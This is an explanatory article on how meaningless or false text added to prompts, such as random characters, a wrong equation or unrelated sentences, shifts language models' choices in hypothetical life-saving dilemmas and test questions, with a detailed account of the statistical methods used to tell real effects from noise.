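# How meaningless or false text in a prompt changes the decisions of language models

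## What counts as meaningless or false context, and should it ever matter?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question by continuing a text. Anything in that text can affect the answer, including material irrelevant to the question. The simplest way to test for this effect is to ask a model the same question with and without the irrelevant material.

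Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between saving four poor people from death (Option A) and saving five rich people from death (Option B), replying with a single letter. The researcher repeats the question many times and records the choice rate, the share of replies that pick each option, as a baseline. Then the researcher asks the question the same number of times with a string of random characters after it. The options are the same as before, so if the choice rate changes by more than chance would explain, the string caused the change. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison among many others, with groups of one to ten people, in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*.

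### From prompt to choice

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as one that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability distribution over the next token. After the question above, that distribution might put 60% on "A", 38% on "B" and the remaining 2% on all other tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next token.

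A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$, the model samples tokens from its own distribution. Lower values favour the most likely token more heavily, and near zero the model picks it every time. Blandfort and colleagues sampled at 1.0, and so did Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) in *The Illusion of Robustness*, which studied exam-style questions preceded by long stretches of irrelevant text. At that setting, identical prompts can produce different answers, so any measured effect has to exceed the noise floor, which is the change between two runs of the same prompt.

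Chat models receive text as messages. A system message, usually from the developer, sets the model's general role (Blandfort and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant."), and a user message contains the question. Software joins the messages into one sequence, with markers to show where each begins, so irrelevant text in any message enters the model's calculation. For models without a chat format of their own, Zhang and colleagues wrote "System", "User" or "Assistant" in front of each part.

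Many models also produce reasoning, text that works through the problem before the answer. Some have a built-in mode for this, often with adjustable effort, and others reason when the prompt tells them to think step by step. The reasoning tokens join the same sequence as the prompt, so a stray string in the prompt can affect the answer directly or by changing the reasoning before it.

### Five kinds of added text

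The experiments add quite different things to their prompts, and the differences matter for what a result means.

1. Random characters or pseudo-words, together known as gibberish. Zhang and colleagues made theirs from a list of 10,000 invented lowercase strings, each three to eight letters long, after removing any that turn up in English too often. They drew from the list at random and put spaces between the draws. One of their texts begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa". Ten thousand tokens of this came to about 21,130 characters, or roughly two characters a token, so each invented word reaches the model in about three pieces.

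2. Random real tokens. Here the draws come from a tokenizer's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which software cuts text. The sample that Zhang and colleagues print starts "Euras Eld kitchenette Findings Bolsonaro" and carries on through several languages and scraps of program code. The sequence means nothing, though many of its parts do, and the researchers point out that some could touch on the question by accident.

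3. A false statement unrelated to the decision. Blandfort and colleagues used the equation "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111", whose left side comes to 8. Anyone who knows arithmetic can understand it and see that it is wrong.

4. A true or harmless sentence unrelated to the decision. In one example from the same study, a survey finds that one of the two groups listens to more jazz. In another, the user would be very happy if the group preferred the color purple. Zhang and colleagues used whole web pages picked at random.

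5. A false claim that bears on the decision, such as a made-up survey in which people preferred saving the poor over the rich. Blandfort and colleagues wrote every such claim in both directions. If the two versions refer to the same survey, at least one of them is untrue, but a model sees only one version at a time and has no means of checking it.

Irrelevant context is the general term for added text that gives no reason to prefer one answer over another. This includes wrong equations and gibberish, but not a survey about whom to save. Falsehood and irrelevance are separate properties, so researchers who add only one sentence that is both false and irrelevant cannot tell which property affected the model's decision.

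The jazz sentence gives no reason to save anybody, but it names one of the two groups, and a model could respond to the name. Blandfort and colleagues wanted a sentence that had the same grammar and named the same group as the real survey claim but was irrelevant. A random string mentions neither group, so a shift after the jazz sentence and a shift after gibberish may have different causes. The study's taxonomy of contextual influences nevertheless puts irrelevant facts, gibberish and malformed statements under one heading.

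Studies also differ in where they place the added text. Blandfort and colleagues put random strings before the question in some trials and after it in others, but always put the wrong equation after it. They put their survey claim before the question and their appeals to emotion at the end, so a comparison of those two can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of position. Zhang and colleagues put their text in a separate user message between the system message and the question. These models process text from left to right, so text before the question can change how the model represents the question, while text after it can only affect later steps.

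### Earlier work

The two early studies that set up this line of research used models long since superseded, so their numbers are out of date. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with two labelled film reviews ("Subpar acting" as negative, "Beautiful film" as positive) and then asked for the label of "N/A". An unbiased model would have split evenly between the labels, but GPT-3 put 61.8% on "Positive". The researchers used such content-free inputs, including gibberish, to measure a model's default answer and correct for it. With this prompt, a real review then had to score above 61.8% to count as positive. Because the content-free text replaced the review, the test did not show how far such text would move the answer to a real question. Two years later Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant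 sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. A problem about the price of fairground rides might gain a remark about somebody's shoe size, or about a neighbor who rides eight kilometers to the bus station. Codex and GPT-3.5 still solved at most 18% of the problems they had solved before, where a problem counted as solved only if the model answered all of its many variants correctly. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults.

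*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested the "N/A" trick with Google's PaLM 2 on a task in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaced both the sentence and the question, predictions leaned towards yes, which the paper suggests is likely because two identical strings look like a match. Random words from the task's own texts also skewed predictions, perhaps because they form accidental links with the worked examples in the prompt. Both explanations are conjectures, but the skew itself shows that a string with no content for a human reader can still have content for a model, which is a difficulty for all gibberish experiments.

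### The invariance norm and its limit

The standard behind all these experiments is simple to state. A decision should not change when the prompt gains no relevant information. For a question $q$, an irrelevant text $c$ and any answer $y$,

$$P(y \mid q, c) = P(y \mid q).$$

Zhang and colleagues state the same expectation in terms of accuracy, which in a desirable model would change little when the added context holds no evidence about the task. They connect it to CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, whose invariance tests alter an input in ways that should not change the prediction. The theoretical reason for this expectation is that someone who weighs evidence correctly does not change their beliefs without new evidence. The practical reason is that agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, take in program logs, search results and old messages at every step.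 Most of this text is irrelevant to the step, and one changed decision can have irreversible effects.

The norm concerns probabilities, so a model can give different answers on two random draws without breaking it. It also demands little, since a model that always saved the rich, with or without the string, would satisfy it. The norm has least force when the options are equally good, because a chooser who is indifferent between them can pick either without error and may as well use a random string to choose. Even then, it would be hard to defend letting a string reliably push the choice towards the rich.

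The norm has a limit because text is also evidence about its source. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained to predict the next word can infer properties of the text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what it generates. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) gives a compatible account of communication, in which context, including who is speaking, influences both what a speaker means and how the speaker words it. The form of a message can therefore carry information about its author. A line of random characters might point to a corrupted file, a toddler at the keyboard, or a researcher running a test.

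Write $z$ for the type of source, and suppose that the odd text $c$ bears on the answer only by way of $z$. Then

$$P(y \mid q, c) = \sum_z P(z \mid q, c)\, P(y \mid q, z).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the answer "A" follows the question 70% of the time in orderly documents and 50% of the time in garbled ones. Without the string, the model assigns a 95% probability to the document being orderly, so the probability of "A" is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69%. With the string, the probability of an orderly document falls to 50%, and the probability of "A" falls to 60%. The choice rate drops nine points even though the string contains nothing about anyone's life or death, and the new rate is correct as a prediction of text.

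Models do make a similar inference from examples. When Blandfort and colleagues placed three sample decisions before the question, models with reasoning switched on often treated them as clues to a hidden rule of the task. After seeing examples that favored right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a hypothesis under which right-handedness has higher value. This is a sensible way to guess what the prompt's author wanted, but a poor reason to let left-handed people die.

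That example also shows the limit of the defense. Evidence about the source of a prompt excuses a change in the model's answer only if the right answer depends on the source. Investment advice should differ between a pensioner and a student, but random characters give almost no evidence about which of them is typing. The right answers to the question of whom to save and to 22 / 2 + 9 don't depend on who is typing at all. A model can therefore fail a person who wants a decision even if it predicts garbled documents very well.

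The idea that gibberish hints at some unusual source has a second weakness. It can explain a shift in any direction after the fact, because one can always imagine a source that would favor the rich and another that would favor the poor. It would be more convincing if it predicted the direction in advance. Andreas draws on earlier findings about intentions, beliefs and goals, which are quite different from random characters.

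A person who received a question about life and death with garbled text at the end would probably ask whether the message had arrived intact. The model has no valid way to ask this when the only allowed answers are "A" and "B". Blandfort and colleagues discarded invalid replies, so any effect of the garbled text on the remaining answers can appear only as a change in the choice rate.

The norm gives no guidance on claims that do bear on the decision. If a survey about whom to save is real, someone who hears of it has received information and may reasonably give it some weight. Whether such a claim should matter then depends on whether it deserves belief. Blandfort and colleagues hold that sensitivity to context can be appropriate when a model adapts to credible evidence or a user's relevant needs, and inappropriate when it yields to social pressure or manipulative framing. They leave the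 criteria for telling these apart to future work.

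## How is a real effect told apart from chance?

If a model's choice rate changes after a researcher adds a random string to the prompt, the researcher has to show that the change is larger than rerunning the same prompt would produce, and then that nothing else about the added text explains it.

### Comparing two choice rates

In the earlier choice between saving poor people and saving rich people, the poor are Option A in half of the baseline trials and Option B in the other half. Some models favor a letter or a position, and without the swap this habit would look like a preference for a group. Similarly, if the poor were always Option A, a string that merely made the model answer "A" more often would seem to help the poor. With a balanced order, that effect cancels out across the two halves.

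The trials with the string balance the order in the same way. Blandfort and colleagues collected eight replies for each of the 100 combinations of group sizes from one to ten, four in each order, for a total of about 800 replies per condition.

The last step is to run the baseline again with fresh random draws. The difference between the two baselines directly measures the noise floor. It averaged 1.1 percentage points on the life-saving questions of Blandfort and colleagues and 1.7 points on BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social stereotypes. The largest difference for a single model and topic was 5.2 points. To save money, the researchers repeated the baselines only for models with reasoning switched off. They ran their gibberish and wrong-equation tests only with reasoning switched on, so those tests have no measured noise floor.

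Suppose the model picks the poor in $k_0$ of $n_0$ baseline replies and in $k_1$ of $n_1$ replies with the string. The choice rates are $f_0 = k_0/n_0$ and $f_1 = k_1/n_1$, and the shift in choice rate is

$$\Delta = f_1 - f_0.$$

With invented numbers, a fall from 400 of 500 replies to 370 of 500 is a shift from 80% to 74%, or minus six points. The shift in log-odds is

$$s = \ln\frac{f_1}{1-f_1} - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0},$$

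which comes to −0.34 in this example. Log-odds are useful near the ends of the scale. A fall from 99% to 93% is also six points, but its log-odds shift is −2.01, because the share of replies against the poor has risen sevenfold. Log-odds become infinite when every reply goes the same way, so Blandfort and colleagues add 0.5 to each count before they divide.

The two-proportion z-test compares the shift with the spread that random sampling would cause. It pools both sets of replies into one rate, $\bar f = (k_0+k_1)/(n_0+n_1)$, and divides:

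$$z = \frac{f_1 - f_0}{\sqrt{\bar f(1-\bar f)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}}.$$

In the example, $\bar f$ is 0.77, the denominator is about 0.027, and $|z|$ is about 2.25. If the string had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02. Most researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

A string may have a real effect even when the p-value is above 0.05. With 800 replies in each condition and a choice rate near 50%, the observed shift must reach about 4.9 percentage points to be statistically significant, so an experiment of that size can easily miss an effect of two or three points.

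The formula also assumes that all replies are independent draws with one fixed probability. Pooled data break this assumption, but fairly harmlessly. A model may answer "ten people or one" identically every time and vary only on close cases, which makes the true noise smaller than the formula implies. Two runs of 800 fair coin flips would differ by 2.0 points on average, compared with the 1.1 points that Blandfort and colleagues measured. A more serious problem arises if the provider updates the model after the baseline run. The update may change the rate, which no formula can separate from an effect of the string. Alternating trials with and without the string guards against this.

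Discarding invalid replies can also make a model's preferences appear to shift when they haven't. Suppose a model refuses to answer mainly when the rich group is larger. It would have picked the rich most often in those questions, so dropping them raises the measured rate of picking the poor. Blandfort and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning. When the prompt urged it to favor men and the male group was larger, 51% of its replies were invalid. Invalid replies were very rare overall, but researchers also need to compare their rates between conditions.

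### Correcting for many tests

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a test of text that has no effect will come out significant one time in twenty. Blandfort and colleagues ran 54 tests of gibberish and wrong equations, two for each combination of three models, three pairs of groups and three kinds of text. If none of the text had any effect, an average of 2.7 tests would come out significant, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 94%.

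The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 54 tests the new threshold is 0.05/54, or about 0.0009. The invented result has p = 0.02, which is far above that, so it does not pass. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but many real effects also fail to pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction has a milder aim. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a researcher declares significant, and $q$ is the chosen limit, usually 0.05. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank $k$ at which

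$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

All results up to that rank count as significant. For example, if five tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, their thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Under Bonferroni, the threshold is 0.01 for all five, so only the first would pass. The invented result could pass Benjamini–Hochberg among 54 tests, but only if at least 27 of them passed.

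Blandfort and colleagues apply this correction to their main results. But they report significance for the 54 tests of nonsensical text at the uncorrected 0.05 level, so some of those significant results may be false alarms.

Neither correction accounts for a baseline that is too high or too low by chance. If each model has one baseline for each pair of groups, each baseline is used in six of the 54 tests. All six comparisons are skewed in the same direction if that baseline comes out three points too high by chance, and the resulting cluster of significant shifts looks like a consistent effect. A second baseline run would expose this, which is another reason to do one for the conditions being tested.

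### When changes cancel out

Exam questions have right answers, so the natural measure is accuracy. An average over many questions can hide large changes, however, because a text that spoils some answers may improve others. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the change in each question separately. Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability when irrelevant text $j$ comes first. With $M$ different texts, the change for question $i$ is

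$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

Instability (INS) is the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, regardless of its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) covers only the questions that suffered most. The researchers sort the changes from most negative to most positive, $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots \le \Delta_{(N)}$, keep the worst $K$ percent, which is $m$ questions after rounding up, and take the average loss:

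$$\text{WTD}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

Suppose accuracy on four questions changes by +0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. The mean change is 0, so overall accuracy is unchanged. INS is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.2. The worst quarter consists of one question, which lost 0.4, so WTD is 0.4.

INS can miss effects that depend on the particular string, because it averages the change in a question's accuracy over the added texts before taking the absolute value. If one string raises a question's accuracy by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, that question contributes nothing to INS.

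### Why noise looks like instability

Both measures come out positive even when the added text has no effect. In an ordinary average, chance gains and losses can cancel, but when absolute values are used, both add to the total. WTD also selects the questions with the worst measured losses, and many of those losses will be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question without added text and 20 with it (two for each of ten texts). If a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% in both conditions, the two measured accuracies will still differ by about 13 points on average. A benchmark made up of such questions would have an INS of about 13 points from noise alone, and the tenth of its questions with the largest drops would appear to lose about 28 points on average. Noise has a smaller effect on real benchmarks, because they contain many questions that a model nearly always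 gets right or wrong, and its measured accuracy on these varies little.

The researchers estimate the floor with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from existing data. For each question, they use only the answers given without added text. From these they draw one group to stand in for the baseline and ten more to stand in for the answers with text. All the groups come from the same source, so any difference between them is noise. They calculate INS and WTD for this simulated experiment and repeat it 1,000 times. The average is the floor, which they subtract from the measured values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, the measured INS was 4.6 points and the floor was 2.2, so almost half of the apparent instability was noise and the corrected INS is 2.4.

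Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is approximate. When the real change on a question is large, noise raises the measured change about as often as it lowers it and adds little to its absolute value, so subtracting the full amount of noise removes too much.

For WTD, the researchers also use a split-sample check. They randomly divide the answers for each question into two halves, each containing answers with and without the added text. They use the first half to pick the worst-affected questions and the second to measure how much accuracy those questions lost. Chance in the first half doesn't affect the second, so questions picked only because of bad luck show no loss on average. The researchers then swap the halves and average the results over 200 random splits. In 31 of their 32 combinations of model and benchmark, this check gives a higher WTD than the bootstrap correction,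 which suggests that the corrected figures are, if anything, too low.

Comparing the same halves tests whether the changes are repeatable. If the changes were pure noise, a question's change in one half would not predict its change in the other, and the correlation between the halves would be about 0. On MMLU-Pro the correlation averaged 0.73 across eight models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both halves use the same ten texts, though, so this result does not show that ten new texts would affect the same questions.

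Researchers can sometimes avoid sampling noise entirely by reading an answer's probability directly from the model instead of sampling answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for the correct option, using models on their own machines, and made no noise correction. The method would work equally well for "A" or "B" in a choice about whom to save. It does not work for a model that reasons before answering, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning text, which is itself sampled.

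### Finding a certainty equivalent

Economic experiments often offer a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 credits and a 50% chance of nothing, which is worth 10 credits on average. (The researchers call the credits "Tokens", but they are unrelated to tokens of text.) The alternative was a sure payment, which ranged from 5 to 15 credits in steps of one. The researchers gave the model each of these eleven choices 50 times.

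At 5 credits most models take the gamble, at 15 they take the sure payment, and somewhere in between they switch. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which they would pick either option half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the share of sure choices at each amount $x$:

$$P(\text{sure} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}, \qquad \text{CE} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}.$$

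Suppose the fit gives $\beta_0 = -18$ and $\beta_1 = 2$. The model takes the sure payment 12% of the time at 8 credits, 50% at 9 and 88% at 10, so its certainty equivalent is 9. It is slightly risk-averse, because it would give up one credit of average winnings to avoid the risk. An added sentence that lowered the certainty equivalent to 8 would have made the model more cautious.

This estimate is noisy too. Mikaelson and colleagues simulate 50 new replies at each amount from the observed shares, fit the curve again, and repeat this 2,000 times to see how much the certainty equivalent varies. In other experiments, they compare two conditions with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the choices separately at each sure amount and then combines the results, so that easy choices at the ends of the list don't hide a difference in the close choices in the middle. They then apply the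 Holm correction, a step-by-step version of Bonferroni that misses fewer real effects.

The spacing of the list limits what the method can detect. If a model always gambles when the sure amount is 9 credits and always takes the sure amount when it is 10, its switching point could be anywhere between the two, and the fitted curve puts it near 9.5. A sentence in the prompt could move the true point from 9.2 to 9.8 without changing any answer, so a model that switches this sharply can look stable while its attitude to risk shifts by up to a credit.

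Mikaelson and colleagues also report the largest difference in certainty equivalent among many versions of the prompt. Like WTD, this measure is based on extreme values, so it grows with the number of versions even when none of them has an effect.

### Controls for the added text

A small p-value shows that adding the string changed the choices, but not that they changed because the string was meaningless. The string also made the prompt longer, changed its format and introduced particular characters. Five controls separate these explanations, and neither Blandfort and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used all of them.

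- Meaningful text of equal length shows whether any long addition would do the same. The researcher has to match length in tokens rather than characters. Zhang and colleagues compared pseudo-words with web pages and random real tokens at 10,000 tokens each, and also varied the length of the pseudo-word text from 10 tokens upwards.

- Several random strings show whether the result belongs to gibberish in general or to one lucky string, which might happen to contain a token related to wealth. Five hundred replies to a single string measure the effect of that string very well and say almost nothing about any other. If ten different strings all push the choice the same way, the odds against coincidence are about 500 to 1. Zhang and colleagues used ten, while Blandfort and colleagues do not break their results down by string.

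- A true equation beside the false one shows whether falsehood matters. "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 8" has the same form as the version that ends in 111. If both shift the choice equally, the cause is something they share, perhaps the presence of arithmetic in a question about lives. Blandfort and colleagues report only the false one. A careful test would use many such pairs, since 8 and 111 also differ in size and in number of digits.

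- A grammatical but irrelevant sentence shows whether the text has to be nonsense at all. Mikaelson and colleagues added six such texts in separate trials, from "It is a Tuesday." to a paragraph on igneous rocks, as a comparison for sentences that might plausibly influence a gamble. The jazz sentence of Blandfort and colleagues does the same job for claims about groups of people.

- Both positions, before and after the question, show whether the location is responsible. The life-saving prompt ends with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B", and a string at the very end separates that instruction from the reply. An effect that appears only there may come from the interruption. To keep position out of their comparison of different texts, Mikaelson and colleagues put every added sentence in one fixed slot.

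## Do random characters or a wrong equation change whom a model chooses to save?

Blandfort and colleagues tested how random characters and a wrong equation affected three models' choices. They found no significant effect on DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B changed whom they chose to save, but almost only when choosing between rich and poor people. The wrong equation changed GPT-5.2's choices more than the random characters did.

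### The test

The task is the life-saving choice from the earlier sections, with groups of one to ten people. The main study compares five pairs of groups, and the researchers kept three for the nonsense test: young and old, men and women, and poor and rich.

In the "wealth" factor, the model chooses whether rich or poor people live. This is not an economic decision, because the model doesn't spend, invest or risk any money. The choice is also hypothetical, and GPT-5.2 sometimes treated it lightly. In several of its reasoning texts, it focused on the word "prefer" in the prompt and concluded that little was at stake ("it's just a preference, right?").

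The researchers put random characters before or after the question, or put the wrong equation ending in 111 after it. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 used their built-in reasoning at low effort. Llama has no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

Each combination of model, pair and text has two tests because the main study ran every cue in two directions, for example once favoring the poor and once favoring the rich. Random characters and equations favor nobody, so the two runs repeat the same condition and should agree. The table shows how many of the two runs for each combination differed significantly from the baseline (p < 0.05).

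| Model | Added text | Young or old | Men or women | Poor or rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Random characters after | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Random characters before | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Wrong equation after | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random characters after | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random characters before | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
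| GPT-5.2 | Wrong equation after | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random characters after | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random characters before | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong equation after | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

### What happened to GPT-5.2's choices

Blandfort and colleagues report the size and direction of the effects only for GPT-5.2. Without added text, it saved the poor in 74% of its replies. That rate fell by 5.4% with random characters after the question and by about 11% with the wrong equation. These falls are almost certainly in percentage points. A relative fall of 5.4% would be only 4.0 points, and with 800 replies in each condition, a fall from 74% must reach about 4.3 points to be statistically significant. If so, GPT-5.2 saved the poor about 69% of the time after random characters and about 63% after the equation.

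The two shifts are about five and ten times the task's average noise floor of 1.1 points, although that floor was measured on models without reasoning. The smaller shift barely exceeds the largest difference between two baselines, 5.2 points on BBQ.

Blandfort and colleagues describe both shifts as favoring the rich. With the wrong equation, though, GPT-5.2 also chose the larger group more often, in about 93% of cases instead of 80%. The two changes turn out to be one and the same, as a little arithmetic shows. Of the 100 combinations of group sizes, 45 have more poor people, 45 have more rich people and 10 are ties. Let $a$ be the rate at which the model saves the poor when they are the larger group, $b$ the rate when they are the smaller group, and $t$ the rate in ties. The overall rate of saving the poor, $P$, and the rate of choosing the larger group, $L$, are then

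$$P = 0.45a + 0.45b + 0.10t, \qquad L = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}.$$

If GPT-5.2 always saves the poor when they are at least as numerous as the rich, $a$ and $t$ are both 1. A larger-group rate ($L$) of 80% then means $b$ is 40% and $P$ is 73%, close to the reported 74%. This is the highest $P$ possible when $L$ is 80%, so few other explanations would fit. With the equation, $L$ is 93%, $b$ is 14% and $P$ is 61%. The calculated fall in $P$ is 12 points, and the reported fall is about 11.

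Without the equation, GPT-5.2 saved a smaller group of poor people over a larger group of rich people about 40% of the time. With the equation, it did so about 14% of the time. It still did not favor the rich over the poor in general, since it seems to have almost always saved the poor when there were at least as many of them as rich people, with or without the equation. A reader who thinks that every life counts equally may prefer the choices it made with the equation. The change still violates the invariance norm, because a wrong equation is no reason to give less weight to poverty.

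The same arithmetic helps to explain why GPT-5.2 looks so stable on age and gender. Outside the wealth pair, it chose the larger group more than 98% of the time. As long as it follows that rule, a string can change its choice only in the ten ties, and reversing half of them would move the overall rate by just five points. A null result on age or gender is therefore weak evidence about how the string would affect a choice that the model finds difficult. This also weakens the null result for DeepSeek, since the five models in the main study chose the larger group in 97% of cases on average when they reasoned. But DeepSeek with reasoning can depart from the rule. Its choices shifted a great deal when a user said that favoring one group would make them happy, so its null result on nonsense does not just reflect a general resistance to changes in the prompt.

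In the main study, GPT-5.2's reasoning weighs the number of lives against fairness to the poor, and Blandfort and colleagues think the shifts are consistent with this conflict. They also guess that strong preferences are more sensitive to noise, but they leave testing this to later work.

### How much the count of significant tests proves

Of the 54 tests, 11 were significant, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance on average. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 11 or more in about one in 16,000 such experiments, but six tests presumably share each baseline, which would make them dependent. Which tests were significant is therefore more informative than how many.

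Nine of the significant results come from the 18 tests that compared rich and poor people. The other 36 tests, which covered age and gender, produced two significant results, and chance alone would produce 1.8 on average. Together, these 36 tests give no evidence of an effect. Their two significant results both came from Llama, with random characters before a choice between men and women, and a single baseline that was off by chance could have produced both.

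Llama's results on rich and poor people are harder to dismiss, since all six tests were significant. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, even though a single unusual baseline could affect all six comparisons. If the added text has no effect, all seven samples (one baseline and six test runs) are the same size, and the noise is normally distributed, then all six runs would differ significantly from a given baseline about once in 2,000 times. This would happen for at least one of the nine baselines (three models times three pairs) about once in 200 times.

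Llama could have changed between the baseline and the later runs. The researchers reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers, which can run the same model differently. Nothing suggests that this happened, and DeepSeek, which they also reached through OpenRouter, shows no such pattern.

For GPT-5.2, the equation and the random characters deserve separate verdicts. A fall of 11 points from 74%, with 800 replies on each side, gives a z of about 4.7. That passes even the Bonferroni threshold for 54 tests, and both runs were significant. A fall of 5.4 points gives a p-value of about 0.017, which fails both Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg. (To pass the latter, a p-value that high would need at least 19 of the 54 tests to pass, and only 11 were significant even before correction.)

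The two runs with random characters after the question also disagree, since only one was significant. A real effect could produce this result. If the true shift were 5.4 points, a test of this size would detect it about two times in three, and exactly one of two runs would be significant about 44% of the time. But if there were no effect, at least one of two runs would still be significant nearly 10% of the time, so the evidence that random characters change GPT-5.2's choices is weak. For the same reason, one significant run with the string at the end and none with it at the start can't show that position matters.

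The equation result is the best supported of GPT-5.2's shifts, but it comes from one equation in one position, with no correct equation for comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence*, describes its method as a pilot.

### Sentences about jazz and board games

Nonsense might disturb a model simply because it is strange. Blandfort and colleagues also tested ordinary sentences that have nothing to do with the decision. They paired four of the persuasive cues from their main study with one irrelevant sentence each. The survey cue is paired with the jazz sentence. The emotional cue, in which the user says they would be really happy if the model favored a group, is paired with the sentence about the color purple. In the user-preference cue, the user says they would personally prefer to save a group, and in the irrelevant sentence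 they would prefer the group to go first in a board game. In the hearsay cue, the user thinks they heard that people tend to prefer saving a group, and in the irrelevant sentence they think they heard something about the group recently.

The researchers ran these on the same three models and the same three pairs of groups, both with and without reasoning. The table gives the average size of the shift in log-odds, first for the relevant cue and then for its irrelevant twin. (The paper prints the relevant value and the difference between the two, and the second figure here follows by subtraction.)

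| Model | Reasoning | Emotional | Survey | User preference | Hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 2.97 / 0.71 | 1.31 / 0.47 | 2.39 / 1.23 | 0.79 / 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 2.59 / 0.15 | 0.34 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 0.29 / 0.15 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
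| Llama 3.3 70B | off | 3.33 / 1.31 | 1.63 / 2.94 | 3.22 / 2.31 | 1.96 / 1.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | on | 0.56 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.09 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.01 |

If a choice rate starts at 50%, a shift of 0.2 moves it to 55%, a shift of 0.7 to 67%, and a shift of 2 to 88%. When choice rates are near 50% and each condition has 800 replies, chance alone would produce shifts averaging about 0.08 in size. Several of the irrelevant sentences had effects no larger than that.

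In five of the six rows, the relevant cues moved the model on average about two to five times as far as the irrelevant ones, so these models respond mainly to what a sentence means. The irrelevant sentences also had some effect, most clearly on DeepSeek without reasoning, where a remark about who should go first in a board game shifted the log-odds by 1.23, enough to move a 50% probability to 77%.

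Llama without reasoning is the exception. Irrelevant sentences shifted its log-odds by 2.02 on average, compared with 2.54 for relevant ones, and the remark about jazz shifted them much more than the survey about whom to save did. Llama seems to have responded largely to the form of the sentence or the name of the group. When it reasoned first, the average effect of the irrelevant sentences dropped to about 0.15.

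A further test supports this reading. The researchers negated the relevant cues, stating for example that people in the survey did *not* prefer saving the poor. A model that understands the sentence should treat this much like a preference for the rich, but a model that reacts to the mention of the poor should not. DeepSeek treated the negated cue as the opposite preference in 86% to 100% of the cases that allowed a comparison, depending on the pair and on reasoning. Llama without reasoning did so in only 62% to 71%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning did so in 43% of the cases about rich and poor people. The researchers trace this low score to the plain request to favor the rich, which pushed GPT-5.2 towards the poor, while the negated request worked as intended.

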